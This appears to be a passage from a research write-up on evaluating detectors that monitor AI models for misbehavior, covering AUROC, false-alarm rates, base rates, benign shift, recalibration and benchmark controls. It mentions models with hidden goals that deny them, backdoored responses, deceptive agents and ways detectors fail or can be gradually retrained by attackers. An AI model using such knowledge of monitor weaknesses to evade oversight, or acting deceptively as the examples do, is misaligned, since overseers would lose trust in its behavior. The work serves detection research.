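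One of the eight models also shows why even a more accurate probe may not reveal a hidden goal. The model promotes a fictional cloud company to enterprise customers and denies doing so, but behaves normally with free users. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to enterprise customers and 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts for free users may not "believe" it has the goal. If that is right, the probe classifies the character's beliefs correctly, but a developer who tested the model only as a free user would not find the hidden goal.

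## Why a good ranking can still give a useless alarm

A detector that measures the right property and ranks examples well still needs a threshold before anyone can act on its scores. Most of the results so far are AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold. A developer who wants to use a detector would need to check separately whether it measures the right property, whether it ranks examples well, and whether it works at the chosen threshold, because a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the others.

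| Question | Measure | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Do anomalous examples score higher than normal ones? | AUROC | The choice of normal and anomalous examples |
| Does the threshold keep its false-alarm rate on new normal data? | False-alarm rate on those data | Benign shift |
| What share of the alarms is real? | Precision | Benign shift and anomaly prevalence |

### From the false-alarm rate to the share of real alarms

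Suppose a detector with detection rate $D$ and false-alarm rate FAR scores $N$ examples, a share $\pi$ of which are anomalous. It raises $\pi D N$ correct alarms and $(1-\pi)\,\text{FAR}\,N$ false ones, so

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)\,\text{FAR}}$$

Suppose a detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and one example in 1,000 is anomalous. Out of 100,000 examples, 100 are anomalous and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 normal examples, so only 1.8% of its alarms are real. If harder questions raise the false-alarm rate to 26%, as in the earlier example of difficulty shift, the share of real alarms drops to 0.35%. Catching every anomaly would raise that share only to 0.38%.

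For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%. Some detectors can't reach that rate at any threshold. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that if a monitor gives its highest possible score to some share of harmless records, every threshold that flags anything has at least that false-alarm rate. For example, if a language model grades behavior from 1 to 10 and gives 2% of normal examples a 10, its false-alarm rate is at least 2% at any such threshold.

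Computer security researchers have known about this problem for decades. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, its false-alarm rate has to be about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms are real. Axelsson expected that staff would soon learn to ignore such a system.

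A detector with low precision can still help reviewers find misbehavior. In the example with 5% false alarms, a reviewer finds one case of misbehavior per 57 alarms, compared with one per 1,000 randomly chosen examples. This greatly reduces the work of finding each case, if the developer has enough reviewers to check about 5,000 alarms per 100,000 examples. The same detector would be a poor basis for blocking answers automatically.

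### Why benchmarks make precision look high

Anomalies usually make up a far larger share of benchmark data than they would of deployment data. In the eleven evaluations of agent monitors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, show that a detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are real, depends heavily on how common failures are. Their detector looks for runs in which an agent fails at its task without any error message. At a 10% false-alarm rate, its precision was 97.8%, but 87% of the test runs were failures, so flagging every run would have given a precision of 87%. They calculate that, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, precision would fall to 25%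 if one run in 20 failed and 6% if one in 100 did. They conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for human review rather than replace that review. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that the precision of a detector of planted instructions falls from 89.3% when one input in ten is an attack to 7.0% when one in 1,000 is.

Precision also depends on which normal examples the test includes. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives," harmless runs that are easy to confuse with attacks. If 2% of runs are attacks, its precision is 11.7% when all the harmless runs are ordinary and 3.9% when they are all hard negatives. A change in the harmless runs alone can therefore cut precision by two thirds.

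A benchmark's builder can report precision at an assumed prevalence, but needs a basis for the assumption. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict a model's unethical actions, assumes 8%. This is an estimate of how often users make malicious requests, which the paper acknowledges is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. The paper calls a monitor informative if it catches at least 75% of the bad cases and at least 70% of its alarms are real. A monitor that just meets both conditions at 8% prevalence raises false alarms on 2.8% of harmless cases. If the true prevalence were one in 1,000 and its error rates stayed the same, only 2.6% of its alarms would be real.

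### Anomaly prevalence is not the answer base rate

Anomaly prevalence is the share of examples on which the model misbehaves. Security researchers, including Axelsson, often call it the "base rate," which makes it easy to confuse with the answer base rate, the share of questions whose correct answer is, say, "true." If 1% of the correct answers are "true" and the model answers every question as intended, the answer base rate is 1% and the anomaly prevalence is zero.

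Anomaly prevalence and the answer base rate also affect precision differently. Anomaly prevalence changes precision directly, without changing the false-alarm rate. If it rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100 in the example with 5% false alarms, precision rises from 1.8% to 15%. The answer base rate affects precision only if the detector flags some answers more often than others. In the earlier example of label shift, a change to 99% "false" answers raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 8.92%. With one anomaly in 1,000 and the same detection rate, that lowers precision from 1.8% to 1.0%, although the model misbehaves as often as before.

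### From curated prompts to real users

The calculations so far take the false-alarm rate as known. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested whether that rate stays the same when the normal data change. They ran five detectors with each of four chat models to detect *jailbreaks*, prompts that try to get a model to produce content it would otherwise refuse. Four of the detectors use a model's internal signals, and the fifth, windowed perplexity, measures how improbable the prompt's text is. The researchers set thresholds for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and counted alarms on 500 harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat.

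| Detector | False-alarm rate on ToxicChat, range over four models |
|---|---|
| MTK (position among harmless and harmful reference prompts) | 11.6% to 27.2% |
| Linear probe | 12.4% to 19.8% |
| GradSafe (similarity of gradients) | 7.8% to 30.4% |
| HiddenDetect (hidden states) | 2.6% to 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 12.2% to 17.4% |

On WildChat, another collection of real users' prompts, the rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model.

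Chance and mislabeled attacks seem unlikely to explain the high false-alarm rates. A threshold based on 200 prompts is imprecise, but chance should rarely push the rate above about 9%, and most combinations exceeded that. MTK raised fewer false alarms when the researchers calibrated it on equally few ToxicChat prompts instead of Dolly prompts, so the source of the prompts mattered, not only their number. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed little, so a few mislabeled attacks are not the cause. Part of the problem for MTK and the probe is that their harmless reference data also included Dolly prompts. They therefore gave Dolly prompts low scores, which made the threshold too low for prompts from other sources. The experiment doesn't separate changes in topic, style and difficulty, so it shows the effect of benign shift in general.

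Calibrating on ToxicChat instead brought MTK's false-alarm rate on other ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but it also lowered detection. GradSafe on the Mistral model caught an average of 75% of attacks across twelve families with the Dolly threshold, but only 35% with the ToxicChat threshold. Much of its apparent success had come from the Dolly threshold, which also flagged 30% of harmless prompts.

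In the recalibrated results, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 on the SAA family of attacks on Llama 3 but caught only 0.2% of them. In the earlier example with bell curves, an AUROC of 0.92 went with 64% detection at 5% false alarms. The difference comes from the shape of the score distributions. If every attack scored just above 92% of the harmless prompts, the AUROC would be 0.92, but a threshold that passes 95% of harmless prompts would also pass every attack. Something close to this happened on Llama 2, where detection of the same family jumped from 11% to 100% as the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

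### A normal baseline that depends on the task

In other cases the ranking holds up well and only the threshold is in the wrong place. Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, detect backdoors using a by-product of *speculative decoding*, a method for making language models faster. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects each one. If the draft model gives token $x$ probability $q(x)$ and the large model gives it $p(x)$, the chance that the large model accepts a proposal is

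$$\sum_x \min\{p(x), q(x)\}$$

The acceptance rate is 1 when the large model and the draft model agree completely and 0 when they have no likely tokens in common. When a trigger activates a backdoor in the large model, a clean draft model doesn't predict the attacker's response, so the acceptance rate drops. The detector flags responses with an unusually low rate.

Acceptance also varies between harmless tasks. It averaged about 0.83 on school mathematics problems, where the next token is often predictable, and 0.68 on news summaries, where many continuations are reasonable. The AUROC was 1.000 on the mathematics problems, 0.979 on chat, 0.965 on programming and 0.874 on summaries. The AUROC was still 0.969 when normal examples from all four tasks were pooled without adjusting for the task.

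Suppose acceptance rates on mathematics and summaries both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.08. A threshold set to flag 5% of normal mathematics responses would be 0.70, and it would flag 59% of normal summaries. Backdoored responses would be easy to distinguish from both, since the acceptance rate for one of the attacks averaged only 0.11. A developer could lower the threshold with little loss of detection, but would first have to know that users had started asking for summaries.

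Wen and colleagues also report that catching 95% of triggered responses on their main chat data meant accepting a false-alarm rate between 3.3% and 9.7% for four kinds of backdoor. If one response in 1,000 were triggered, between 1% and 3% of the alarms would be real.

### Strict thresholds and what counts as one alarm

Deception detectors show the same gap between AUROC and detection. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or sorting email, and added pressures such as a corrupted file or an order from an authority. A language model judged whether the agents' reports misled the user. The researchers fed records of the runs to a different, open model and trained a linear probe on that model's activations to recognize false claims. They tested the probe on 37 runs with such claims and 295 without.

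The probe's AUROC was 0.979. It caught all 37 deceptive runs at a 5% false-alarm rate, but only 21 (56.8%) at 2% and 7 (18.9%) at 1%. These percentages are rough because there were so few runs, but the drop is too large to be noise. The same probe is therefore excellent for a developer who can tolerate 5% false alarms and poor for one who can tolerate only 1%.

These false-alarm rates are also per turn, while the detection rates are per run. Runs averaged 16 turns and one flagged turn is enough to raise an alarm, so more than 2% of honest runs may trigger one. If the AUROC compares whole runs, as the counts of 37 and 295 suggest, it limits how large that share can be. At the 2% setting and every stricter one, the probe misses at least 43.2% of the deceptive runs. If it flags a share $s$ of honest runs at the 2% setting, the area above the ROC curve is therefore at least $0.432s$. The whole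 area is only $1 - 0.979 = 0.021$, so $s$ is at most 4.9%. If one run in 50 were deceptive, using the per-turn rate in the formula would give a precision of 37%, but the true precision could be as low as 19%.

A low false-alarm rate per call can still produce flags in most episodes. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe that scores every call an agent makes to flag those that leak information. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% per call, 59% of episodes had at least one flag. The figure would have been about 69% if flags were independent, but they tended to cluster in the same episodes. The per-call rate is the right measure if each flag sends one call to a reviewer, but if a flag stops the whole episode, the developer needs a threshold calibrated on episodes.

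### Recalibrating on deployment traffic

The usual remedy for a drifted threshold is to reset it on recent, representative traffic, as Wen and colleagues and Tehabsim and colleagues recommend. This works well when the developer knows that the new examples are normal. Naagarajan and Streif changed how randomly their agent chose its words, which lowered their detector's AUROC from 0.818 to 0.793. Refitting the detector to new successful runs raised it to 0.814. They could identify the successful runs because a program could check the state of the database after each task.

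Deployment traffic seldom comes with such a check. Wen and colleagues argue that most of it should be harmless, and simple arithmetic shows when that is good enough. Suppose a developer sets the threshold so that it flags a share $\alpha$ of recent traffic, and the model misbehaves on a share $\pi$ of it. Even if all the misbehavior is among the flagged examples, the false-alarm rate on normal examples is still at least

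$$\frac{\alpha - \pi}{1 - \pi}$$

If the threshold is recalibrated to flag 5% of examples and one example in 1,000 is unnoticed misbehavior, the false positive rate on normal examples is still about 4.9% even when all the misbehavior is flagged. The misbehavior therefore hardly moves the threshold, and recalibration is fairly safe when misbehavior is rare, even though that rarity also makes precision low.

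Recalibrating the threshold on recent examples is risky when misbehavior is more common than the target false-alarm rate. Suppose a perfect detector, with an AUROC of 1, scores 1,000 recent examples, of which 50 are anomalous. With a 1% target, the recalibrated detector flags only the ten highest-scoring examples, all of which are anomalies. It raises no false alarms, but it misses the other 40 anomalies and would miss about 80% of similar ones in future.

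In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) measured this effect with image detectors. When 5% of the calibration images were outliers, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.4%, below the 1% target. With a clean calibration set, the detectors would have caught 1.96 times as many outliers. They also prove that contamination makes a detector too cautious only if outliers tend to score higher than normal examples. If the ranking is reversed, as it was for some detectors on SciQ, contamination can raise the false-alarm rate instead.

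Discarding the most suspicious calibration examples without checking them can cause too many false alarms. When Bashari and colleagues removed the top 5% of scores, they also removed unusual but normal images, and the false-alarm rate rose to 3.6%. Having people label the 50 highest-scoring images and removing only the confirmed outliers raised detection to 1.79 times the uncorrected level and kept the false-alarm rate at 0.8%. Calibrating only on 50 randomly chosen labeled images caught nothing, because 50 examples are too few to set a 1% threshold.

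Refitting the whole detector adds a further risk, because misbehavior then also shapes what the detector treats as typical. Naagarajan and Streif mixed failed runs into their trusted data until 30% of it came from failed runs. A detector based on the agent's activations kept its AUROC (0.842 before, 0.849 after), probably because most steps of a failed run look normal. The AUROC of a detector based on the text of whole runs fell from 0.857 to 0.753. Even with a stable AUROC, the first detector might have caught fewer failures, because a threshold set on the contaminated data could be too high.

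A low overall rate of misbehavior offers less protection if the developer sets separate thresholds for different kinds of traffic, because the misbehavior may be concentrated in one of them. In the earlier example with three regions of activations, accepting recent traffic from region C as normal would silence all 280 alarms, of which 200 might be real. An attacker can also exploit recalibration. Axelsson listed as a weakness of anomaly detection that intruders might gradually train a system to accept their activity as normal.

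A developer can reduce this risk by reviewing a sample of the examples that the old threshold flags and the recalibrated one passes. But this only works where reviewers can recognize misbehavior, and on the hardest questions they may have no better way to judge an answer than the developer had when collecting the trusted data.

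## Designing a benchmark that holds answers and difficulty fixed

A benchmark builder knows which examples are anomalous and can choose the questions, unlike a developer monitoring a deployed model. The builder can therefore keep the answers and the difficulty the same for normal and anomalous examples, so that differences in answers or difficulty cannot explain a detector's score.

### Crossing answers, difficulty and behavior

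In a *crossed* design, every combination of answer, difficulty and behavior occurs. If the trusted data are easy questions with the answer "true," the test set has four groups of questions: easy true, easy false, hard true and hard false. Each group has as many normal examples as anomalous ones.

| Test questions | Difference from the trusted data | In the original Population set |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, "true" | None | Exist, but not in the reported results |
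| Easy, "false" | Answer | Do not exist |
| Hard, "true" | Difficulty | Do not exist |
| Hard, "false" | Both | The whole test set |

If the AUROC is lower on easy "false" questions than on easy "true" ones, the change of answer is the likely cause. Comparing hard "true" questions with easy "true" ones isolates the effect of difficulty in the same way. The Population results cover only the bottom row, which can't separate the effects of answer and difficulty.

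"Answer" here means the correct answer, not the model's output. On the same question, a model that misbehaves by answering wrongly gives a different output from a well-behaved one, so the builder cannot hold both the correct answer and the output fixed. Including questions with each correct answer keeps this difference from skewing the overall score in most cases. For example, suppose a useless detector flags every output of "false" and is tested on questions where the faulty rule gives the wrong answer. Its AUROC is 1 when the correct answer is "true" and 0 when it is "false," which averages to 0.5. SciQ's test set had almost no questions whose correct answer was "true," which fits the scores far below chance there.

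Crossing properties requires many examples. With 50 normal and 50 anomalous examples in a group, a detector that scores at random will have an AUROC outside 0.39 to 0.61 about one time in twenty. Averaging over four such groups narrows the range to 0.44 to 0.56, but each additional two-valued property doubles the number of groups to fill.

### Matching each anomalous example with a normal one

With a quirky model, the benchmark builder can ask every question twice, once with an Alice-like name and once with a Bob-like name. The two prompts then have the same correct answer and the same difficulty, however difficulty is measured. Assigning the names to questions at random instead makes the answers and difficulty match on average.

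When a model misbehaves spontaneously, the benchmark builder can't choose where it happens and must find similar normal examples afterwards. Researchers face the same problem in *membership inference*, which means determining whether a text was in a model's training data. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined several attempts at such matching. In one, researchers compared books that Project Gutenberg, an online library, had added before and after February 2019, keeping only those first published between 1850 and 1910. But the library had apparently changed the format of its prefaces, including the endings of links from ".htm" to ".html". Using short strings like these from the first 1,000 characters, Das and colleagues identified 55.1% of the training books at a 1% false-alarm rate, without consulting the model.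 When they ignored the formatting and used only the text of the books, they still identified 16.6%.

In *Matching in studies of classification accuracy*, a paper on medical tests, Janes and Pepe find that even with good matching, the analysis still has to adjust for the matched properties.

### Computing the AUROC within strata

To see why, compare two detectors on questions of two difficulties. The "difficulty detector" gives every easy question a score of 1 and every hard question a score of 3, whatever the model does. The "misbehavior detector" gives normal examples the same scores but adds 1 if the model misbehaves. Among questions of equal difficulty, the difficulty detector always has an AUROC of 0.5 (counting ties as half) and the misbehavior detector always has an AUROC of 1. The pooled AUROC depends on the mix:

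| Normal examples | Anomalous examples | Difficulty detector, pooled | Misbehavior detector, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% easy | 90% hard | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 50% easy | 50% easy | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 90% hard | 90% easy | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The difficulty detector scores 0.90 in the top row without using any information about misbehavior. The misbehavior detector ranks examples perfectly at each level of difficulty, yet it scores 0.19 in the bottom row. The matched design in the middle row removes the difficulty detector's misleadingly high score. But the misbehavior detector's score is still too low, because a quarter of the pairs compare an easy anomalous example with a hard normal one.

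The remedy is to compute the AUROC separately in each *stratum*, a group of examples with the same answer and difficulty, and average the results:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{adj}} = \sum_s w_s\,\text{AUROC}_s$$

Here $w_s$ is the share of anomalous examples that fall in stratum $s$. The weighted average is the area under the covariate-adjusted ROC curve, which Janes and Pepe (2006) proposed in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*. Their example is PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. Men with cancer tend to be older, and older men tend to have higher PSA, so part of the marker's apparent accuracy on the pooled curve comes from age.

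The adjusted curve describes a test with a separate threshold for each stratum, chosen to give every stratum the same false-alarm rate. The misbehavior detector gets its perfect score only if its operator can tell easy questions from hard ones and set thresholds of 1.5 and 3.5. An operator with a single threshold gets the performance in the pooled column. A benchmark should therefore report both the adjusted and pooled results. It should also report the AUROC in each stratum, because the adjusted AUROC is an average weighted by each stratum's share of the anomalies. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 on easy questions and 0.55 on hard ones has an adjusted AUROC of 0.91 if 90% of the anomalies are easy and 0.59 if 90% are hard.

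Strata can also be too broad to fully remove a cue. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that in LinuxArena, a set of recorded agent runs, the average length of an agent's commands predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.905. Within quartiles of length, it still had an AUROC of 0.607. A monitor reached 0.896 within the same quartiles, so it was probably not just ranking runs by length.

For a continuous measure of difficulty, *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Janes, Longton and Pepe, 2009) describes a way to adjust the AUROC without strata. The method first models how the scores of normal examples depend on difficulty, for instance with a linear regression. It then gives each anomalous example a percentile, the share of normal examples of the same difficulty that score below it. The average of these percentiles is the adjusted AUROC.

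### Tests with nothing to find

A *negative control* is a test on data without misbehavior, where a misbehavior detector should score 0.5. Any separation must come from something other than misbehavior.

The simplest control compares trusted examples with normal examples of the same kind, keeping both groups out of the fit. A result that differs from 0.5 by more than chance allows points to a mistake in the procedure. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) recommends repeating such a random split twenty times and checking that the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

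Next, the builder can compare easy normal examples with hard normal ones, treating the hard ones as anomalous. In the earlier bell-curve example, where hard questions raised scores by 2 points, this comparison would give an AUROC of 0.92. The detector achieved the same AUROC on real misbehavior, so its operator could not tell hard normal examples from misbehavior by score. Comparing normal "true" examples with normal "false" ones measures the effect of the answer in the same way.

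The most demanding control keeps the whole test set but replaces the model with one that lacks the behavior being tested for. Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, which aimed to detect whether a model that makes predictions from tables had trained on a particular data set. They fitted an anomaly detector to the model's responses to data sets it had not trained on, then scored a mix of training and other data sets. They repeated the procedure with a "blind" model that had trained on none of these data sets.

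| Model under test | AUROC | AUROC with the blind model |
|---|---|---|
| SAP-RPT-1-OSS | 0.652 | 0.442 |
| TabDPT | 0.583 | 0.472 |
| nanoTabPFN | 0.502 | 0.502 |
| Real-TabPFN-2.5 | 0.566 | 0.581 |

The blind model's 0.581 suggests that the 0.566 for Real-TabPFN-2.5 reflects differences between the data sets themselves. Without this control, the 0.566 might be mistaken for a weak trace of Real-TabPFN-2.5's training data. The control mattered even more when Wahdany and colleagues trained classifiers with labels. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.675 for TabDPT and 0.686 for the blind model.

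They take the difference between the columns as the true signal. For SAP-RPT-1-OSS the difference is 0.210, but the model's AUROC is only 0.152 above chance. The difference is larger because the blind model scored below 0.5. Using it as the signal is right only if the shift lowered both models' scores equally, which is hard to know when they differ in design and training.

For a quirky benchmark, the builder can create a closer control by fine-tuning the same base model on the same prompts, but with correct answers for both groups of names. Fine-tuning runs that fail to plant the misbehavior can also serve as controls. Johnston and colleagues meant to exclude these runs because they did not expect detectors to work without anomalous behavior, but the runs are informative for that same reason. Mistral had not learned Bob's rule for modular addition, yet the AUROC was 0.999, so this negative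 control failed.

Controls can also include harmless examples that look like misbehavior. *Position* (2026), a critique of evidence in misalignment research, describes tests of existing deception probes on honest examples that look deceptive, such as a model translating a deceptive line or playing a game of "wrong answers only." The probes often had high false-alarm rates.

### Predicting the label from nuisance variables alone

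A *nuisance-only baseline* uses properties such as length, correct answer and difficulty to predict which examples are anomalous, with no access to the model's activations. If it does well, a detector could also do well without detecting misbehavior.

In membership inference, such baselines overturned a whole set of published results. Das and colleagues built simple classifiers from dates, words and short strings, and beat the best reported attack on all eight data sets they tried. Five of these were:

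| Data set | Measure | Best published attack | Classifier without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia pages) | Detection at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (book excerpts) | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Gutenberg (books) | Detection at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | Detection at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv papers, February against March 2023 | Detection at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |

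WikiMIA's training texts come from pages about events before 2017, and its other texts come from pages about events since the start of 2023. Checking only whether the latest date in a text is before 2023 detected 52.3% of the training texts. LAION-MI's captions were selected so that the two groups would be hard to tell apart on average. But the captions from outside the training data had been machine-translated, so stray foreign characters occurred almost only in the training captions.

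These results show that the data sets can't provide evidence that an attack works. They don't prove that the attacks detect nothing about training, because the simple classifiers learned from labeled examples of both groups, which many attacks don't have, and a genuine but weak attack could perform worse than them. Das and colleagues recommend using models whose developers split the data at random before training, so that no baseline can beat chance except by luck.

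For anomaly detection, it makes sense to run two versions of the baseline. A classifier trained on labels estimates how well the nuisance variables could predict those labels. An anomaly detector fitted only to the trusted examples' lengths, answers and difficulties is a fairer comparison, because the detector being tested has no labels either. Leaving out one variable at a time then helps identify which ones are responsible. On TruthfulQA, the six surface features in *Judging by the Cover* had an AUROC of 0.715. Removing the count of negations lowered it to 0.641, while removing most of the others hardly changed it.

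A matched test set sets the baseline to 0.5 by design, so it can't be used to measure how much a detector adds to what a developer could learn from difficulty alone. Janes and Pepe stress that this added value differs from the adjusted AUROC, and that either can be high when the other is low. Measuring the added value requires examples in their natural proportions.

### Why subtracting the baseline goes wrong

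Subtracting the difficulty-only baseline's AUROC from the detector's can understate the misbehavior signal when the AUROCs are close to 1. Suppose that misbehavior and difficulty each raise a score by 2 standard deviations, all the normal examples are easy, and all the anomalous ones are hard. The detector's AUROC is then 0.998 and the baseline's is 0.92, a difference of 0.08. If the normal and anomalous examples were equally difficult, the detector's AUROC would be 0.92, which is 0.42 above chance.

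Braun found a less obvious bias in a study of whether benchmark questions had leaked into a model's training data. A linear probe on activations learns to distinguish the benchmark's questions from similar ones that the model has presumably not encountered. Since the probe can also use differences in wording, Braun trains another classifier on nuisance features and defines the *excess separability* at layer $\ell$ as

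$$\Delta_\ell = \text{BA}_\ell - \text{BA}_{\text{nuis}}$$

where BA is balanced accuracy. In simulations without any leak, a test of the largest $\Delta_\ell$ should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time. The actual rate depended on how many nuisance features the baseline used:

| Nuisance features | Baseline accuracy | False-alarm rate of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.652 | 3% |
| 400 | 0.609 | 53% |
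| 1,200 | 0.570 | 99% |

With more features and the same number of examples, the baseline classifier estimates the useful direction less precisely, so its accuracy falls. Subtracting this lower accuracy leaves a larger excess. A researcher who added more nuisance features to be thorough would therefore find stronger evidence of a leak even though none existed.

Braun's correction compares layers with one another. If the weights $w_\ell$ sum to zero, then $\sum_\ell w_\ell\,\Delta_\ell = \sum_\ell w_\ell\,\text{BA}_\ell$, and the baseline cancels. The test then checks whether the two sets become easier to separate in deeper layers. Differences in wording alone can also produce this trend, and in simulations where they did, the false alarm rate reached 72%. Braun therefore splits the unfamiliar questions into two halves that differ in wording, measures the same trend between the halves, and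 subtracts it. This brought the false alarm rate back to 5%.

On real models, however, the estimated trend varied so much between random splits that its standard deviation was 1.3 to 1.6 times that of the test statistic under the null hypothesis. Including this uncertainty raised the only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Subtracting a control from a result adds the control's error. Comparing normal and anomalous examples within strata avoids this problem because it subtracts no baseline. Where stratifying isn't possible, reporting the baseline next to the detector's score is safer than reporting only the difference.

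### Repairing Population and SciQ

None of these methods can fix the original Population questions. The 30,000 cutoff leaves no hard "true" questions to match with hard "false" ones, and AUROC can't be computed for a stratum without examples.

The question therefore has to change. One option is to ask about each city twice, with a cutoff at half its population and another at double:

| City | Recorded population | Cutoff with answer "true" | Cutoff with answer "false" | Bob's answer to both |
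|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanaa | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 | False |
| Leiria | 45,000 | 22,500 | 90,000 | False |
| Enola | 6,300 | 3,150 | 12,600 | True |

The answers "true" and "false" are now equally common for large cities, and also for small ones. Bob's rule depends only on the country, so he gives the same answer to both questions about a city and gets exactly one right. If half of the cities at each level of difficulty are in populous countries, then half of the questions on which Alice and Bob agree have the answer "true" and half have the answer "false."

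A model may be unable to estimate a small town's population to within a factor of two, and its honest guesses on the new questions would then be a poor example of normal behavior. Cutoffs at a tenth and ten times the population would make the questions easier, but the answer for a cutoff of 20 million is almost always "false," so a model could answer without using any information about the city. A baseline that predicts the correct answer from the cutoff alone would show how serious this problem is. The builder would also have to drop cities with missing population data, fine-tune new models, and check that they follow Bob's rule in every group.

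SciQ needs a different fix because its difficulty measure is the loss of weaker models, which may have been biased toward "yes." The builder could pose each question once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, and use the average loss as the difficulty of both versions. In the earlier example, a model always gives "yes" a probability of 70%, so its loss is 0.36 when the correct answer is "yes" and 1.20 when it is "no." Both versions would get a difficulty of 0.78, so the bias would no longer make "no" questions look harder.

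### Balance and realism

Real users don't ask equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and a model may well misbehave more on the hard ones. A balanced benchmark removes the shifts in answers and difficulty that a deployed detector must handle. It also prevents the detector from using difficulty as evidence, even where difficulty does help predict misbehavior. Johnston and colleagues argue that finding out whether anomaly detection will work in a real case requires benchmarks closer to the intended task.

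This is a good reason to report the balanced and shifted versions side by side, with the same model and detector, but not a reason to skip balancing. If a detector does badly on a realistic test set, a developer needs to know whether it cannot recognize the misbehavior or whether a benign shift lowered its score. A low score on both versions suggests that the detector doesn't recognize the misbehavior, while a low score only on the shifted version suggests that the shift is the cause.

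Developers can also reweight a crossed benchmark's results to match the mix of questions they expect in practice. Suppose a detector's false-alarm rates are 2% on easy "true" questions, 6% on easy "false," 10% on hard "true" and 30% on hard "false." The balanced average is 12%. If a developer expects 60% of questions to be hard "false," 20% hard "true" and 10% each of the easy kinds, the weighted average is 0.6 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% + 0.1 × 6% + 0.1 × 2% = 20.8%. The same weighting works for detection rates, using the expected mix of anomalous examples. With the original Population set, a developer couldn't make this calculation for any mix that includes hard "true" questions.

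Reweighting assumes that deployment questions resemble the benchmark's questions within each group. If real users also write longer prompts or ask about other subjects, the rates within the groups may change, and the developer would need normal examples from actual use to measure the change.

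## Adjusting the detector for benign shift

A benchmark builder can match the questions for normal and anomalous examples, but a developer has to monitor whatever users ask. If users' questions differ harmlessly from the trusted data, the developer can try adjusting the detector's threshold, the activations it uses or the way it compares examples. Each adjustment assumes that some kind of difference is harmless, because the developer cannot establish this from the data alone.

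### Estimating the new mix of answers

To correct for label shift, a developer needs the answer base rate in deployment, where the correct answers are unknown. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate it from a classifier's predictions:

1. On held-out trusted data, count how often the classifier predicts each answer when a given answer is correct. These rates form its *confusion matrix*.
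2. Count how often it predicts each answer in deployment.
3. Solve for the mix of correct answers that would produce those predictions.

Suppose the classifier predicts "true" for a share $a$ of the questions whose answer is "true" and a share $b$ of those whose answer is "false." If a share $q$ of the deployment questions have the answer "true," the share of "true" predictions is $m = aq + b(1-q)$, so

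$$q = \frac{m-b}{a-b}$$

With $a$ = 90%, $b$ = 20% and $m$ = 34%, the base rate is 0.14/0.70 = 20%. Counting the predictions would have given 34%.

The developer then reweights the calibration scores. If half of the trusted answers are "true," each "true" example gets a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and each "false" example a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The new threshold is the score with 5% of the total weight above it. In the earlier example, where the false-alarm rates were 1% for "true" and 9% for "false," the old threshold would flag 7.4% of normal examples under the new mix, and the new threshold would flag 5%.

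Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) proposed an older method that uses the classifier's probabilities. It starts from the trusted base rate, adjusts each probability for the current estimate, averages the adjusted probabilities over the deployment questions to get a new estimate, and repeats. In the example, the estimates go from 50% to 35% to 28% and settle at 20%. This method can use more of the classifier's information, but the probabilities must be well calibrated.

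Both methods assume that the questions within each answer class have not changed. They also need trusted examples of every answer. In the Population set, no trusted answer is "false," so a developer could not measure $b$.

Anomalous examples corrupt the estimate because the classifier makes predictions for them too. If a share $\pi$ of deployment examples are anomalous and the classifier predicts "true" for a share $c$ of them, the estimate is off by

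$$\frac{\pi\,(c - m_0)}{a-b}$$

where $m_0$ is the share of "true" predictions among normal deployment examples. Suppose 10% of examples are anomalous and the classifier predicts "true" for all of them. The error is 0.1 × 0.66/0.70, or 9 percentage points, so the estimate is 29% instead of 20%. With a poor classifier that predicts "true" for 60% of "true" questions and 50% of "false" ones, the error would be 48 points.

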